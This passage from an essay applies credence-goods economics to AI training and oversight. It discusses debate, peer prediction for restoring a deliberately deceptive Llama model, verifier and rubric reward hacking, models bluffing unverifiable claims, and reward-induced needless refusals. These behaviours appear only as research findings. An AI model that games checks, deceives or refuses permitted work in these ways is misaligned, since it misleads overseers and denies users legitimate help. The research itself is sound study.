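All of this assumes that the developer can tell who the experts are. John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that people generally can't do this in a field they don't understand. The post opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic because the client has hired a real expert. He argues that a client who knows so little is at least as likely to hire someone equally ignorant, or someone happy to hide the problems.

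The argument also applies to preference training. Choosing which of a model's answers to reward is like choosing whom to hire, so a rater who cannot recognize expert reasoning cannot reliably reinforce it. Trial and error does not help either, because a client who does not notice a failure cannot correct it. Wentworth's preferred remedy is for clients to learn more about the subject themselves, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

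A reader reviewing Wentworth's post objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so even an amateur can get some value from an expert. This difference helps little with credence goods, but people often hire experts successfully for those too.

Patients often cannot judge their medical treatment, but other doctors can judge much of it, and licenses and professional standards let patients rely on that judgment. Similarly, a developer that knows no pharmacology can check that a rater is a registered pharmacist and compare her choices with those of other pharmacists.

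This reply depends on a profession whose members can judge one another. Alignment research, Wentworth's own subject, tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. It has no settled standards for who counts as an expert, so the argument is stronger there. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a middle position. Researchers can evaluate some of this work through experiments and formal methods, and the speaker hopes that AI systems that do that part well will help people with the more conceptual part.

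### Critiques and debates by other models

Another model can point out flaws that a rater would miss. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and co-authors at OpenAI, people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they saw a model's critiques of it. In 2024, McAleese and co-authors, also at OpenAI, trained a critic model to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time.

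The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Rewarding a critic for finding faults encourages what the economists call overdiagnosis, even though the critic is not rewarded for the answer it reviews. This critic was itself trained on raters' preferences, so some of the difficulty raters have in judging answers carries over to judging critiques. Because the reviewers were programmers, the study provides little evidence of how well critiques help lay raters.

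Debate is a better-studied way of helping non-experts. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and co-authors, the questions were about a passage that the debaters could quote and the judge could not read, though the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

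Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, greater persuasiveness was associated with less accurate claims. The difference may arise because a debater faces an equally skilled opponent who has access to the same passage and can expose a misleading argument.

The judge in this experiment lacked a text, which is easier to make up for than expertise. In another 2024 study, Kenton and co-authors tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat direct answering when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed on other tasks. A debate about ibuprofen should go well if one side can quote the official leaflet for the woman's blood pressure medicine, but it may go badly if it depends on weighing conflicting studies. The models in all these experiments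 were much weaker than current ones, and stronger debaters could be better at exposing errors or at defending them.

A second model helps less if it shares the first one's errors. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions wrongly. If a reviewer with different blind spots misses 30% of those errors, 6% of all answers are wrong and undetected. A second model trained on similar texts and raters might miss 90% of the errors, which leaves 18%. The second model's agreement would also make users more confident in those wrong answers.

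Debate gives some protection when the possible answers are fixed in advance, because the rules require one side to argue for the correct one. An open question has no fixed list of answers, so both copies of the model may omit the drug interaction and debate only whether to take the ibuprofen before or after food.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

A buyer who cannot judge any of the mechanics might still learn something by comparing their diagnoses. Peer prediction is a payment rule based on this idea. Economists developed it to reward honest reports that nobody can check, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

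Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, acts as the scorer. It estimates how probable each answer is, first without help and then after reading one of the other answers. An answer earns points if reading it makes the others easier to predict. With answers *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and *m* scorers, the score of answer *s* is

$$S_s=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\sum_{t}\Big[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\Big],$$

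where *t* runs over the answers being predicted and Pr*ⱼ* is the probability that scorer *j* assigns. No term in the formula refers to the correct answer.

Suppose three models answer the ibuprofen question, each with either a warning or reassurance. The single scorer initially assigns a probability of 0.4 to a warning. This rises to 0.7 after it sees a warning in another answer, or falls to 0.2 after it sees reassurance. The table shows each answer's score for predicting the other two.

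| What the three models answer | Score of each warning | Score of each reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three warnings | 1.12 | – |
| Two warnings, one reassuring answer | −0.13 | −1.39 |
| One warning, two reassuring answers | −1.39 | −0.41 |
| Three reassuring answers | – | 0.58 |

In the second row, the warnings score higher, although the scorer initially assigned reassurance a higher probability. Ranking the answers correctly didn't require any knowledge of pharmacology.

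With only two possible answers, this amounts to rewarding the majority. Real answers contain more information than a choice between two options. Those in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often predict the mistakes other people will make, but those mistakes do not reveal the solution. A well-informed answer can therefore help the scorer predict both right and wrong answers.

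### The honesty theorem

The theorem treats each model's belief about the answer as a private signal, which the model can report truthfully or misreport. It assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the models and scorers assign the same probability to every combination of beliefs. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, which means that no model can raise its expected score by misreporting if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score.

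Honest reporting is rewarded because the expected score measures how much information one answer contains about the others. Distorting a belief cannot add information and may remove some. A vague answer also loses points because it contains less information, so the rule discourages undertreatment by models that know more than they say.

Honesty in this sense means reporting what one believes, so a model that believes ibuprofen is safe for the woman is honest when it tells her so. The theorem does not guarantee that honest answers are correct. It also covers only one model deviating at a time, so it does not rule out several models cheating together.

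Qiu and colleagues regard the shared prior as unrealistic, since models learn from different data. They prove a second theorem in which priors may differ, as long as they come from the same population and the differences are bounded. Honesty is then approximately optimal if there are enough models and scorers. The theorem can require many of both. For a question with four possible answers, moderate disagreement and a small tolerance for error (*I*₀ + *L*₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 in the paper's notation), the formula gives about 1,500 models and 1,500 scorers. The training experiment used four models and one scorer, so it was not an application of the theorem, but its success is evidence about how the method performs in practice.

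### Restoring a deceptive model's truthfulness

In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive. A scorer with only 135 million parameters ranked the answers. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, using direct preference optimization.

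This training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scorer was not told which answers were correct. Having a model judge the answers directly restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The choice of scoring rule therefore mattered, but the task was favorable because three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. Together, these results suggest that the training can undo damage, but not that it can make a sound model more accurate.

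Smaller scorers often worked better than larger ones. Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, but a weak one has to rely on witnesses, so honest testimony helps a lot and dishonest testimony does visible damage. Direct judging shows the opposite pattern, with judges doing worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

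The same reversal appeared when the researchers measured how well the scores correlated with whether an answer was right. With half a billion parameters, the correlation was 0.19 for peer prediction and −0.02 for a direct judge. With 7 billion, it was −0.16 for peer prediction and 0.24 for the judge. A developer who has a capable and trustworthy judge would do better to use it. Peer prediction is for cases where no such judge exists, and even then its score for a single answer is unreliable. Across 36 pairings of scoring and answering models, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on between 44% and 81% of questions.

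Performance also depended on the subject. Average scores correlated strongly with average accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The method worked better for reasoning than for recalling facts. This is a drawback for questions like the one about ibuprofen, which mostly depend on knowing one fact.

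### Errors that all the answers share

The last row of the example shows a serious problem with peer prediction, which can penalize the only correct answer. If all three models reassure the woman, each scores 0.58, which is more than a warning scores when the models disagree. If a single model switched to the warning, its score would fall to −1.39.

Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four models were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two models were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive models, and results were mixed with three. The method also worked when the answering models came from different families and equal numbers were honest and deceptive, so it does more than reward similarity to a majority.

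A further test is closer to preference training because one of the deceptive models was the one that Wen and colleagues had trained for the reading task. Weak scorers could still tell its answers from honest ones, but the group also included honest models that had not learned its habits. If developers trained every model in the group on the approval of similar raters, the convincing wrong answer could become the easiest to predict.

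Adding more models of the same kind would not help. The group needs some models that got their information elsewhere, for example from the drug's official leaflet, and even these will lose points if they are a small minority.

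## Verification and liability

Second opinions and peer prediction judge an answer by comparing it with other answers. A developer can also inspect how the model produced the answer, or test whether the answer solves the problem. Inspecting the work corresponds to what economists call verifiability. The rater can open the cited sources, read the steps and see a log of the tools the model ran. Testing the result corresponds to liability, because the model earns a reward only if its answer solves the problem, for example if the program it wrote works.

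Inspection mainly prevents overcharging, which here means claiming work that wasn't done. A rater can use a log of commands to catch a coding assistant that reports tests it never ran, but the log doesn't show whether the assistant chose the right tests. The reassuring answer about ibuprofen could cite three genuine studies of healthy adults. A rater who opened all three would find that they exist and support the text, but wouldn't learn that the woman's other medicines change the advice.

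In a 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, verifiability helped buyers little, mainly because sellers posted prices that made undertreatment more profitable. Making a model's work visible in training has the same weakness if the reward favors one kind of answer regardless of the question.

### A reward with equal markups

In training, the cost of an answer depends on how rarely the starting model gives it. Suppose a model gives a short, routine answer 80% of the time and a long answer that deals with complications 20% of the time. Half of the questions need the short answer and half need the long one. With β at 0.1, markups are equal if the reward for a long answer is higher by

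$$r_L - r_S \;=\; \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(L)} \;=\; 0.1 \times \ln 4 \;\approx\; 0.14.$$

Raters also know a little about what each question needs. Suppose this knowledge adds 0.3 points to the suitable answer's score, the gap that results when about 57% of raters prefer that answer. The table shows how often the trained model then gives the suitable answer.

| Extra reward for any long answer | Questions that need the short answer | Questions that need the long answer |
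|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 83% |
| 0.14 (equal markup) | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 35% | More than 99% |

In the last row, raters like to see sources and steps for their own sake, and the model overtreats most people who ask a simple question. With no extra reward, it undertreats one in six people who ask a hard question.

Equal markup keeps a preference for length from outweighing what raters know, but it can't replace that knowledge. If raters had no idea which answer a question needed, the model in the middle row would choose correctly half the time. The developer can measure the starting model's probabilities, but these vary by question, so any fixed bonus for long answers will be too large for some questions and too small for others.

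### Paying for claims that nobody can check

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a closely related condition. In one task, a model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. No test can fully confirm the answer "correct", so the model receives the reward for that answer without a check, even when the function is buggy.

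Let *b* be the reward for answering "correct", *r* the reward for a valid failing input, and *p* the share of the model's proposed inputs that are valid. On a buggy program, bluffing by answering "correct" earns *b*, while honestly trying to find a failing input earns *pr* on average. These rewards are equal when *pr*/*b* = 1, which is the equal-markup condition with the risk of failure as the cost. One of the models started with *p* = 0.735, so if "correct" earns 1 point, a valid failing input must earn more than 1.36 points for honesty to have the higher average reward.

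Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on both sides of this threshold in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model nearly always bluffing, but most runs well below it did. Slightly below it, some models avoided this because they got better at finding valid evidence before bluffing took over. On one set of logic puzzles with *pr*/*b* at 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest. Four control runs had the same average reward at the start but rewarded honest attempts at random. All four collapsed, because the model got no extra reward for improving.

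A much higher reward for finding bugs also did harm. With *pr*/*b* at 3, two code models classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. At 2, the models judged correct programs about as well as before training. The ratio can therefore be somewhat above equal markup without damage, but not far above it.

One of the collapsed models still represented the right answer internally but had stopped outputting it. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity before this training, could still recover the answer afterward.

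The same arithmetic applies to rewards for saying "I don't know". Suppose a model can answer 70% of questions correctly, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If "I don't know" earns 0.8, answering earns less on average than abstaining, and the model learns to decline questions it would usually get right. If "I don't know" earns 0.5, the model keeps answering. Strict liability for wrong answers produces refusals unless the developer sets the reward for abstaining with the model's ability in mind.

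### Tests and answer keys

When a program can check the whole answer, developers can train a model without raters' judgments. The program may run unit tests on code, compare a number with an answer key or verify a formal proof. The model gets no reward for a wrong result, however fluent its explanation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this kind of training with driving the recent progress of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

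This liability is only as strict as the checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker that runs only the visible tests, or accepts a program's printed output as evidence of success, can reward code that doesn't do the job. For example, if the tests use only two lists, a model asked for a function that finds the largest number in any list could pass by storing the two answers.

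Such tricks matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model writes a working program 30% of the time and a fake that passes the tests 3% of the time. If training removes every program that fails, one in eleven of the remaining programs is a fake. On a harder problem, where only 1% of programs work and 3% are fakes, three quarters of the remaining programs are fakes, although the test score is perfect in both cases.

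*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites earlier work in which gaming alone produced near-perfect scores on some of the main benchmarks. It proposes planting known loopholes in a task so that a program can detect when a model uses one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tests the checker with many odd inputs before any training, in the hope of finding the loopholes first.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured the damage from defective checkers in a task where the researchers could calculate the true reward exactly. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain the decisions of rules written as computer programs, and compared an exact checker with versions that each had one defect. One lenient checker lowered the true reward in every repetition of the experiment, significantly in most, and models exploited another lenient checker even more.

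Many expert questions have no answer key, so it matters whether training on checkable questions also improves answers to the rest. In the same study, training with the exact reward did not worsen answers to other questions, but it did not significantly improve them either. The models were small and the task narrow, so this is weak evidence about leading models. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that has learned to write working programs has also learned to mention drug interactions.

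### Rubrics that physicians write

Developers who have no answer key can ask experts for a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. A second model then checks the answer against each item. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. Once a pharmacist has written "warns against ibuprofen with these medicines", the grading model can apply her criterion in every later check.

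GPT-4.1 is an imperfect grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared its verdicts with those of physicians and obtained a score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the gap may reflect disagreement among the physicians themselves. That is hard to settle because 94% of the cases have exactly two physician graders (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026), so most disagreements are ties.

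Even a perfect grader would also miss errors that the rubric doesn't cover. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took model answers to medical questions, planted a single error in each and graded both versions. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The rubric scores often stayed the same. In one case, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose and scored practically as well as the original.

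Rubrics worked best where a criterion named the fact in question. In a separate test on difficult errors, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. The share of pairs in which the right and wrong answers received the same score rose from 3.6% to 39%. The pharmacist's criterion would catch an answer that omits the interaction, but she can't list in advance every false statement a model might add.

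Other critics object to the criteria themselves. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench weights its items without a transparent rationale and does not tie them to the strength of the medical evidence. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a model to look for flawed criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. The model flagged 30% for bundling several requirements and 65% as misaligned or too rigid. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a model was judging physicians' work.

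### What happens when rubrics become rewards

The usual rubric reward adds up the points for each item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the problem with this as "equal reward, unequal cost". A reminder to drink plenty of water may earn as many points as the decision to send a patient to the emergency room, though a model can produce the reminder very easily. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, found that critical criteria were much harder to meet. On five hard clinical cases, three leading models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria and only 32% to 42% of the critical ones.

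*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such a reward. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that measured whether it got the main decision right for the user. Its answers became four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

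The researchers could predict this before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they only paraphrased an answer.

A penalty for length may not improve a model's decisions. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which would take about 26 points off the reply about the baby. But when the researchers cut the trained model's answers by 42%, its decisions scored no better. Grouping the criteria and giving credit only when an answer met all of those in a group did help. Suppose a model includes the reminder about water 90% of the time and the emergency advice 30% of the time. If each item earns separate points, an improvement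 of ten percentage points on either is worth the same. If both must be present, the same improvement raises the chance of credit by 9 percentage points for the emergency advice and by 3 for the water.

Their full method also withholds credit from a group if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score for the main decision from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the 54.1 of the untrained model, whose cautious answers left out much of what the rubrics required. This grouping resembles the bundling that *Are We Grading Properly?* counts as a flaw. Bundling criteria makes it harder to measure which parts of an answer are good, but it can produce a better reward because the model can't earn credit for the easy parts alone.

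A language model did the scoring instead of clinicians, but two AI judges who saw no rubric agreed with the general finding, preferring the untrained medical model in 66% and 94% of comparisons. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar reversal when training used a different, more reliable grader. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 86% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78%. Improving the grader therefore does not solve the problem if the rubric leaves out what makes an answer good.

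### Machine-checked proofs

Liability is strictest in mathematics. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A layperson who can't follow the proof can still rely on the result, and a model can't win approval with a confident tone. A false theorem would pass only if the checker had a fault.

The layperson still has to check what the proof establishes. Suppose a hospital wants a program that calculates doses, and a model delivers one with a checked proof that it never exceeds the safe maximum. A program that always recommends a dose of zero would have a valid proof of this statement, but every patient would go untreated. The hospital also needed a guarantee that the dose is high enough to work, and only someone who knows medicine would think to include it and get the numbers right. With a proof checker,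 an expert no longer has to review the proof but still has to review the statement, which is much shorter.

Even a proof of the right statement may not give people what they wanted from the work. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, grants that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but argues that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. People who solved a famous problem usually had to find new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If a system quickly produces many correct solutions, solving problems may no longer lead to this understanding.

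Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they have interpreted difficult human ones.

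The dispute is partly about whether people will do that work once nobody needs it to settle the question, which a proof checker can't determine. This matters less to a buyer who needs only the result, such as an engineer who wants to know that a control program can't fail in a certain way. The mathematicians wanted a fuller treatment of the problem than a checked solution provides.

### Certificates, minimum standards and legal liability

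Users don't design rewards, and they rarely see how a company trains its models. Outside institutions can try to give the company a reason to care about reliability. Zhang and colleagues compare three such institutions in a model of two competing AI providers. In that model, truthful certificates can fail because users who don't understand them choose by price and speed.

Suppose, for example, that reliable answers are worth $2 to each user, and that the reliable model costs each user $0.30 in waiting time and the company $0.30 per user in computing. Reliability is then worth $1.40 more per user than it costs, before development. But if only 30% of users understand the evidence for it, the benefit users perceive averages $0.60, which equals the combined cost of waiting and computing. A company that built the reliable model would earn no more than before, so it could not recover any of the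 development cost.

If one company built the reliable model anyway and half the users were on it, society would gain $0.70 per user in the market, minus the development cost. So when that cost is between zero and $0.70 per user, both companies offer the unreliable model, although it would be better if one offered the reliable model. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. In their full model, a company can also spend money to make its certificate easier to understand, but it does so only if enough additional customers respond.

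The three remedies act at different points:

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | More users recognize and pay for reliability | Does little if few users understand it |
| Minimum standard | Companies may not offer the unreliable model | Also removes cheap, fast models from uses where errors hardly matter |
| Legal liability | Unreliable answers cost the company money | Requires someone to trace the harm to the answer |

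In the example, a liability rule that made unreliability cost the company an expected $0.50 per user would change its incentives as much as raising the share of users who understand certificates from 30% to 55%. The rule would work even if no users understood them. A minimum standard would force both companies to pay for development, so it is worthwhile only if development costs each company less than $0.70 per user. For a casual use in which reliability is worth only $0.50, the standard would do harm even if development were free, because waiting and computing already cost $0.60.

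Zhang and colleagues conclude that standards suit fields such as medicine, where errors are harmful to nearly everyone, and that liability is most useful where harm is large and traceable. They also suggest combining the remedies, for example by reducing the liability of companies that pass an audit. These conclusions come from a theoretical model, which assumes that the law can attach a cost to unreliable answers.

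That assumption is weakest for credence goods. Even if the woman who took ibuprofen discovers the damage to her kidneys, she might struggle to show that the chatbot's advice caused it. Unlike the software in the laboratory, a court hears only the cases that somebody brings.

Companies may also respond to the threat of lawsuits by protecting themselves instead of the user. Zhang and colleagues warn of needless refusals, and the Chinese hospital chatbot's readiness to recommend tests may be another example. Even a company that sincerely wants to avoid harmful answers has to know which answers are harmful. Legal liability doesn't provide that knowledge, but it can give the company a reason to hire pharmacists as raters or rubric writers.

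### Buyers who can check at a cost

Users can check many claims with some effort, for example by opening a cited source, looking up a medicine's leaflet or asking another chatbot. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) studies a buyer who hears a recommendation and can then pay for information about whether it is true. The seller must solve the buyer's problem but can charge for an expensive treatment when a cheap one was enough.

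Suppose a minor problem costs the seller 2 to fix and is worth 4 to the buyer, a major one costs 8 and is worth 10, and both are equally common. If checking is impossible, the seller charges the full 4 or 10, and the buyer can keep the seller honest only by turning down most of the expensive recommendations. The seller earns 2 by reporting a minor problem honestly and would earn 8 by calling it major if the buyer accepted. Lying is therefore no more profitable than honesty when the buyer accepts only one expensive recommendation in four. Every recommendation is then true, but three quarters of the major problems go unsolved.

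If checking is free, the seller has no reason to lie and everyone gets the right treatment, but the seller charges the full value, so the buyer gains nothing. Kim's main result is that the buyer does best when checking has a moderate cost. The buyer can then credibly refuse to look into an expensive recommendation, and the seller has to lower the price to make checking worthwhile. Both sides are better off than when checking is impossible. Some cheating persists, because a buyer who was sure of the seller's honesty would never pay to check.

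The buyer's benefit comes from the lower price, so it doesn't carry over to raters, who don't pay a price set by the model, but the link between trust and checking still applies. Suppose a rater needs five minutes to check a citation, and approving a false one does as much harm as wasting an hour of work. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one citation in twelve is false. Once training has reduced the share to 5%, a sensible rater stops checking, and the reward no longer discourages false citations. They can then become more common until checking is worthwhile again.

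A developer can break this cycle by deciding in advance to check some answers however trustworthy the model seems. If an invented citation gains 0.2 points when unchecked, and auditors check one answer in ten, the penalty for inventing one has to exceed 1.8 points to outweigh the gain on average. If they check one in a hundred, the penalty has to be nearly 20 points, and the model may train for a long time before it first receives it.

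## Reputation, ratings and leaderboards

Buyers who cannot check a repair often choose a garage by its reputation. Reputation gives a seller a reason to be honest only if buyers can see how the service turned out, know who provided it, and can return or tell others. Diners can do all of this after a bad meal. But if a garage replaces an engine unnecessarily and the car then runs well, the owner doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

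*Reputation in Markets*, an MIT lecture (Wolitzky, 2024), covers a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn that makes the first condition precise. In the model, a firm can invest in quality, and customers learn about quality only from occasional public events. If these events happen equally often at good and bad firms, no firm invests. If the events are breakdowns, which happen only at bad firms, well-regarded firms keep investing because they have the most to lose, while firms with a poor reputation may stop investing.

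### Buyers who learn by refusing

Someone who accepts a treatment usually can't tell afterwards whether it was necessary. *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets* (Fong, Liu and Meng, 2018) gives the example of a surgeon who recommends an operation on an injured knee. A patient who recovers after the operation doesn't know whether rest would have worked, but would have found out by refusing the operation and resting, because a minor injury heals and a serious one gets worse.

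In their model, one long-lived expert serves a series of buyers, and treatment is worth its cost only for serious problems. Each buyer's experience becomes public, as on a review website. If a buyer refuses treatment and the problem turns out to be minor, everyone learns that the expert lied, and nobody buys from the expert again. Buyers must therefore refuse often enough to make lying risky. The share of recommendations they accept is

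$$\gamma^* \;=\; 1-\frac{1-\delta}{\delta\,\alpha}\cdot\frac{l_s-c+\varepsilon}{l_s-c}.$$

Here α is the share of problems that are serious, *l*ₛ is the loss from an untreated serious problem, and *c* is the cost of treating it. Treating a minor problem costs ε less. The discount factor δ is the weight the expert gives to each future period relative to the one before.

Suppose half of the problems are serious, an untreated serious problem costs the buyer 10, and treatment costs the expert 6 for a serious problem and 5 for a minor one. The expert charges 10, so buyers lose nothing by refusing. With δ at 0.9, they accept 72% of recommendations. The expert is honest, but 28% of serious problems go untreated. With δ at 0.99, buyers accept 97%, because an expert with more to lose needs less monitoring. They can never accept every recommendation, because the expert could then lie without being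 caught.

A less patient expert may instead charge everyone the same moderate price and treat every problem, including minor ones that are not worth treating. The 2022 version of *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets* finds undertreatment by very patient experts and overtreatment by moderately patient ones. When several experts compete and a second visit is cheap, buyers can compare recommendations instead of leaving the problem untreated. Every serious problem then gets solved, but experts still lie sometimes, as in Wolinsky's model of second opinions.

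### An honest mechanic who avoids the right repair

Reputation can also make an honest seller behave worse. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) describe a market in which a mechanic's wish to look honest destroys all the gains from trade. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) explain the argument in *When is Reputation Bad?*, as does Wolitzky.

Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer gains 10 from the right repair and loses 20 from the wrong one. An honest mechanic shares these gains and losses, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Customers initially believe there is a 1% chance that this mechanic is dishonest. They can see his past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them.

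If each mechanic served only one customer, the market would work well. An honest mechanic would do the right repair, and the customer would gain 9.85 on average.

An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines and a dishonest one replaces all of them, so over a series of customers, each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest. After seven in a row, the probability has risen from 1% to 56%, and after eight it is 72%. Customers should stay away once it exceeds two thirds, because a dishonest mechanic leaves them 5 worse off on average. A single tune-up proves that the mechanic is honest, because a dishonest mechanic never does one.

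Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row because each car needed one, and the eighth car also needs a new engine. Replacing it earns him 10 now but drives away all future customers. A tune-up costs him 20 now but proves his honesty, after which he earns 10 from every later customer. If δ is above 0.75, he does better by choosing the tune-up, even though it is the wrong repair.

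The eighth customer can foresee that, whatever the car needed, an honest mechanic would do a tune-up and a dishonest one would replace the engine. Either way the customer would lose 5 on average, and so does not come.

Seven engine replacements in a row, rather than eight, are therefore enough to end the mechanic's business. A mechanic who has replaced six engines faces the same temptation with the next car, so the seventh customer stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, who stays away even though the mechanic is 99% likely to be honest.

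This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire the mechanic, but the average gain still shrinks toward zero as he becomes more patient.

Ely and colleagues trace the problem to two features. Customers can stay away, which leaves the mechanic no chance to prove himself, and any behavior good enough to attract them will sometimes look like cheating. The market can recover if enough mechanics would do the right repair regardless of the effect on their reputation, but when both types are rare, these mechanics must far outnumber dishonest ones. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can also be avoided if customers, too, care about the long run.

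It doesn't help much if customers forget the past. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, customers who see only a few recent repairs never learn enough to change their decisions, so reputation neither harms nor helps. If they see a longer record, the market fails again.

Little experimental evidence supports such a complete collapse. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) cites laboratory experiments by Grosskopf and Sarin in which reputation did practically no harm, though it also helped less than the theory predicts.

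### Judging a source by what one already believes

In 2006, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro described another way the wish for a good reputation can distort information. Readers who cannot check a news report judge the newspaper partly by whether the report fits what they already believe, so newspapers slant their reports toward those beliefs.

Even rational readers who don't enjoy flattery can find sources more credible when they agree with them. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim is true and thinks a source is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The reader would expect an expert to confirm the claim with 80% probability and a guesser with 50%. The reader should therefore raise the probability that the source is an expert to 62% if the source confirms the claim, and lower it to 29% if the source contradicts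 it. An expert who knows that the claim is false therefore loses credibility by saying so.

If the reader later learns the truth, the penalty disappears. A source that turned out to be right has a 67% probability of being an expert, whatever the reader believed beforehand, and one that turned out to be wrong must be a guesser. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predicted less slant where readers can check reports against independent evidence, as they can check a weather forecast against the weather. Competition can also reduce slant, because a rival may expose the error.

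Wolitzky covers a similar result by Scharfstein and Stein about financial advisers. An adviser who wants to look smart cannot always report honestly when one investment is widely expected to do better, because recommending that investment makes a better impression.

### Which results describe a model trained on approval

In preference training, the reward model pools the judgments of all the raters, so it combines their opinions more thoroughly than any market combines buyers' opinions. But raters usually haven't seen how acting on a response turned out, so the pooled judgments are only first impressions.

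The model of the refused operation fits an AI company better than an AI system in training. Ordinary preference training scores each answer without regard to the system's record, and an honest answer now doesn't win it customers later. A company has future customers, and some of them will learn something by ignoring its advice. But refusing advice works as a check only when the consequences are quick and clear. If the woman with the sore back ignores a warning and takes ibuprofen for a week without noticing any harm, she may wrongly conclude that the warning was unnecessary.

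For the same reason, the mechanic's market cannot unravel step by step in training. Raters must choose one of the two answers, and they don't know how many warnings the model gave to earlier users. But if raters dislike chatbots that send everyone to a doctor, and cannot tell which referrals are necessary, they may still mark down a necessary one. Training then makes the model avoid referrals, just as the mechanic avoids replacing engines, although the model is not trying to protect a reputation. No study in this literature has measured how often this happens.

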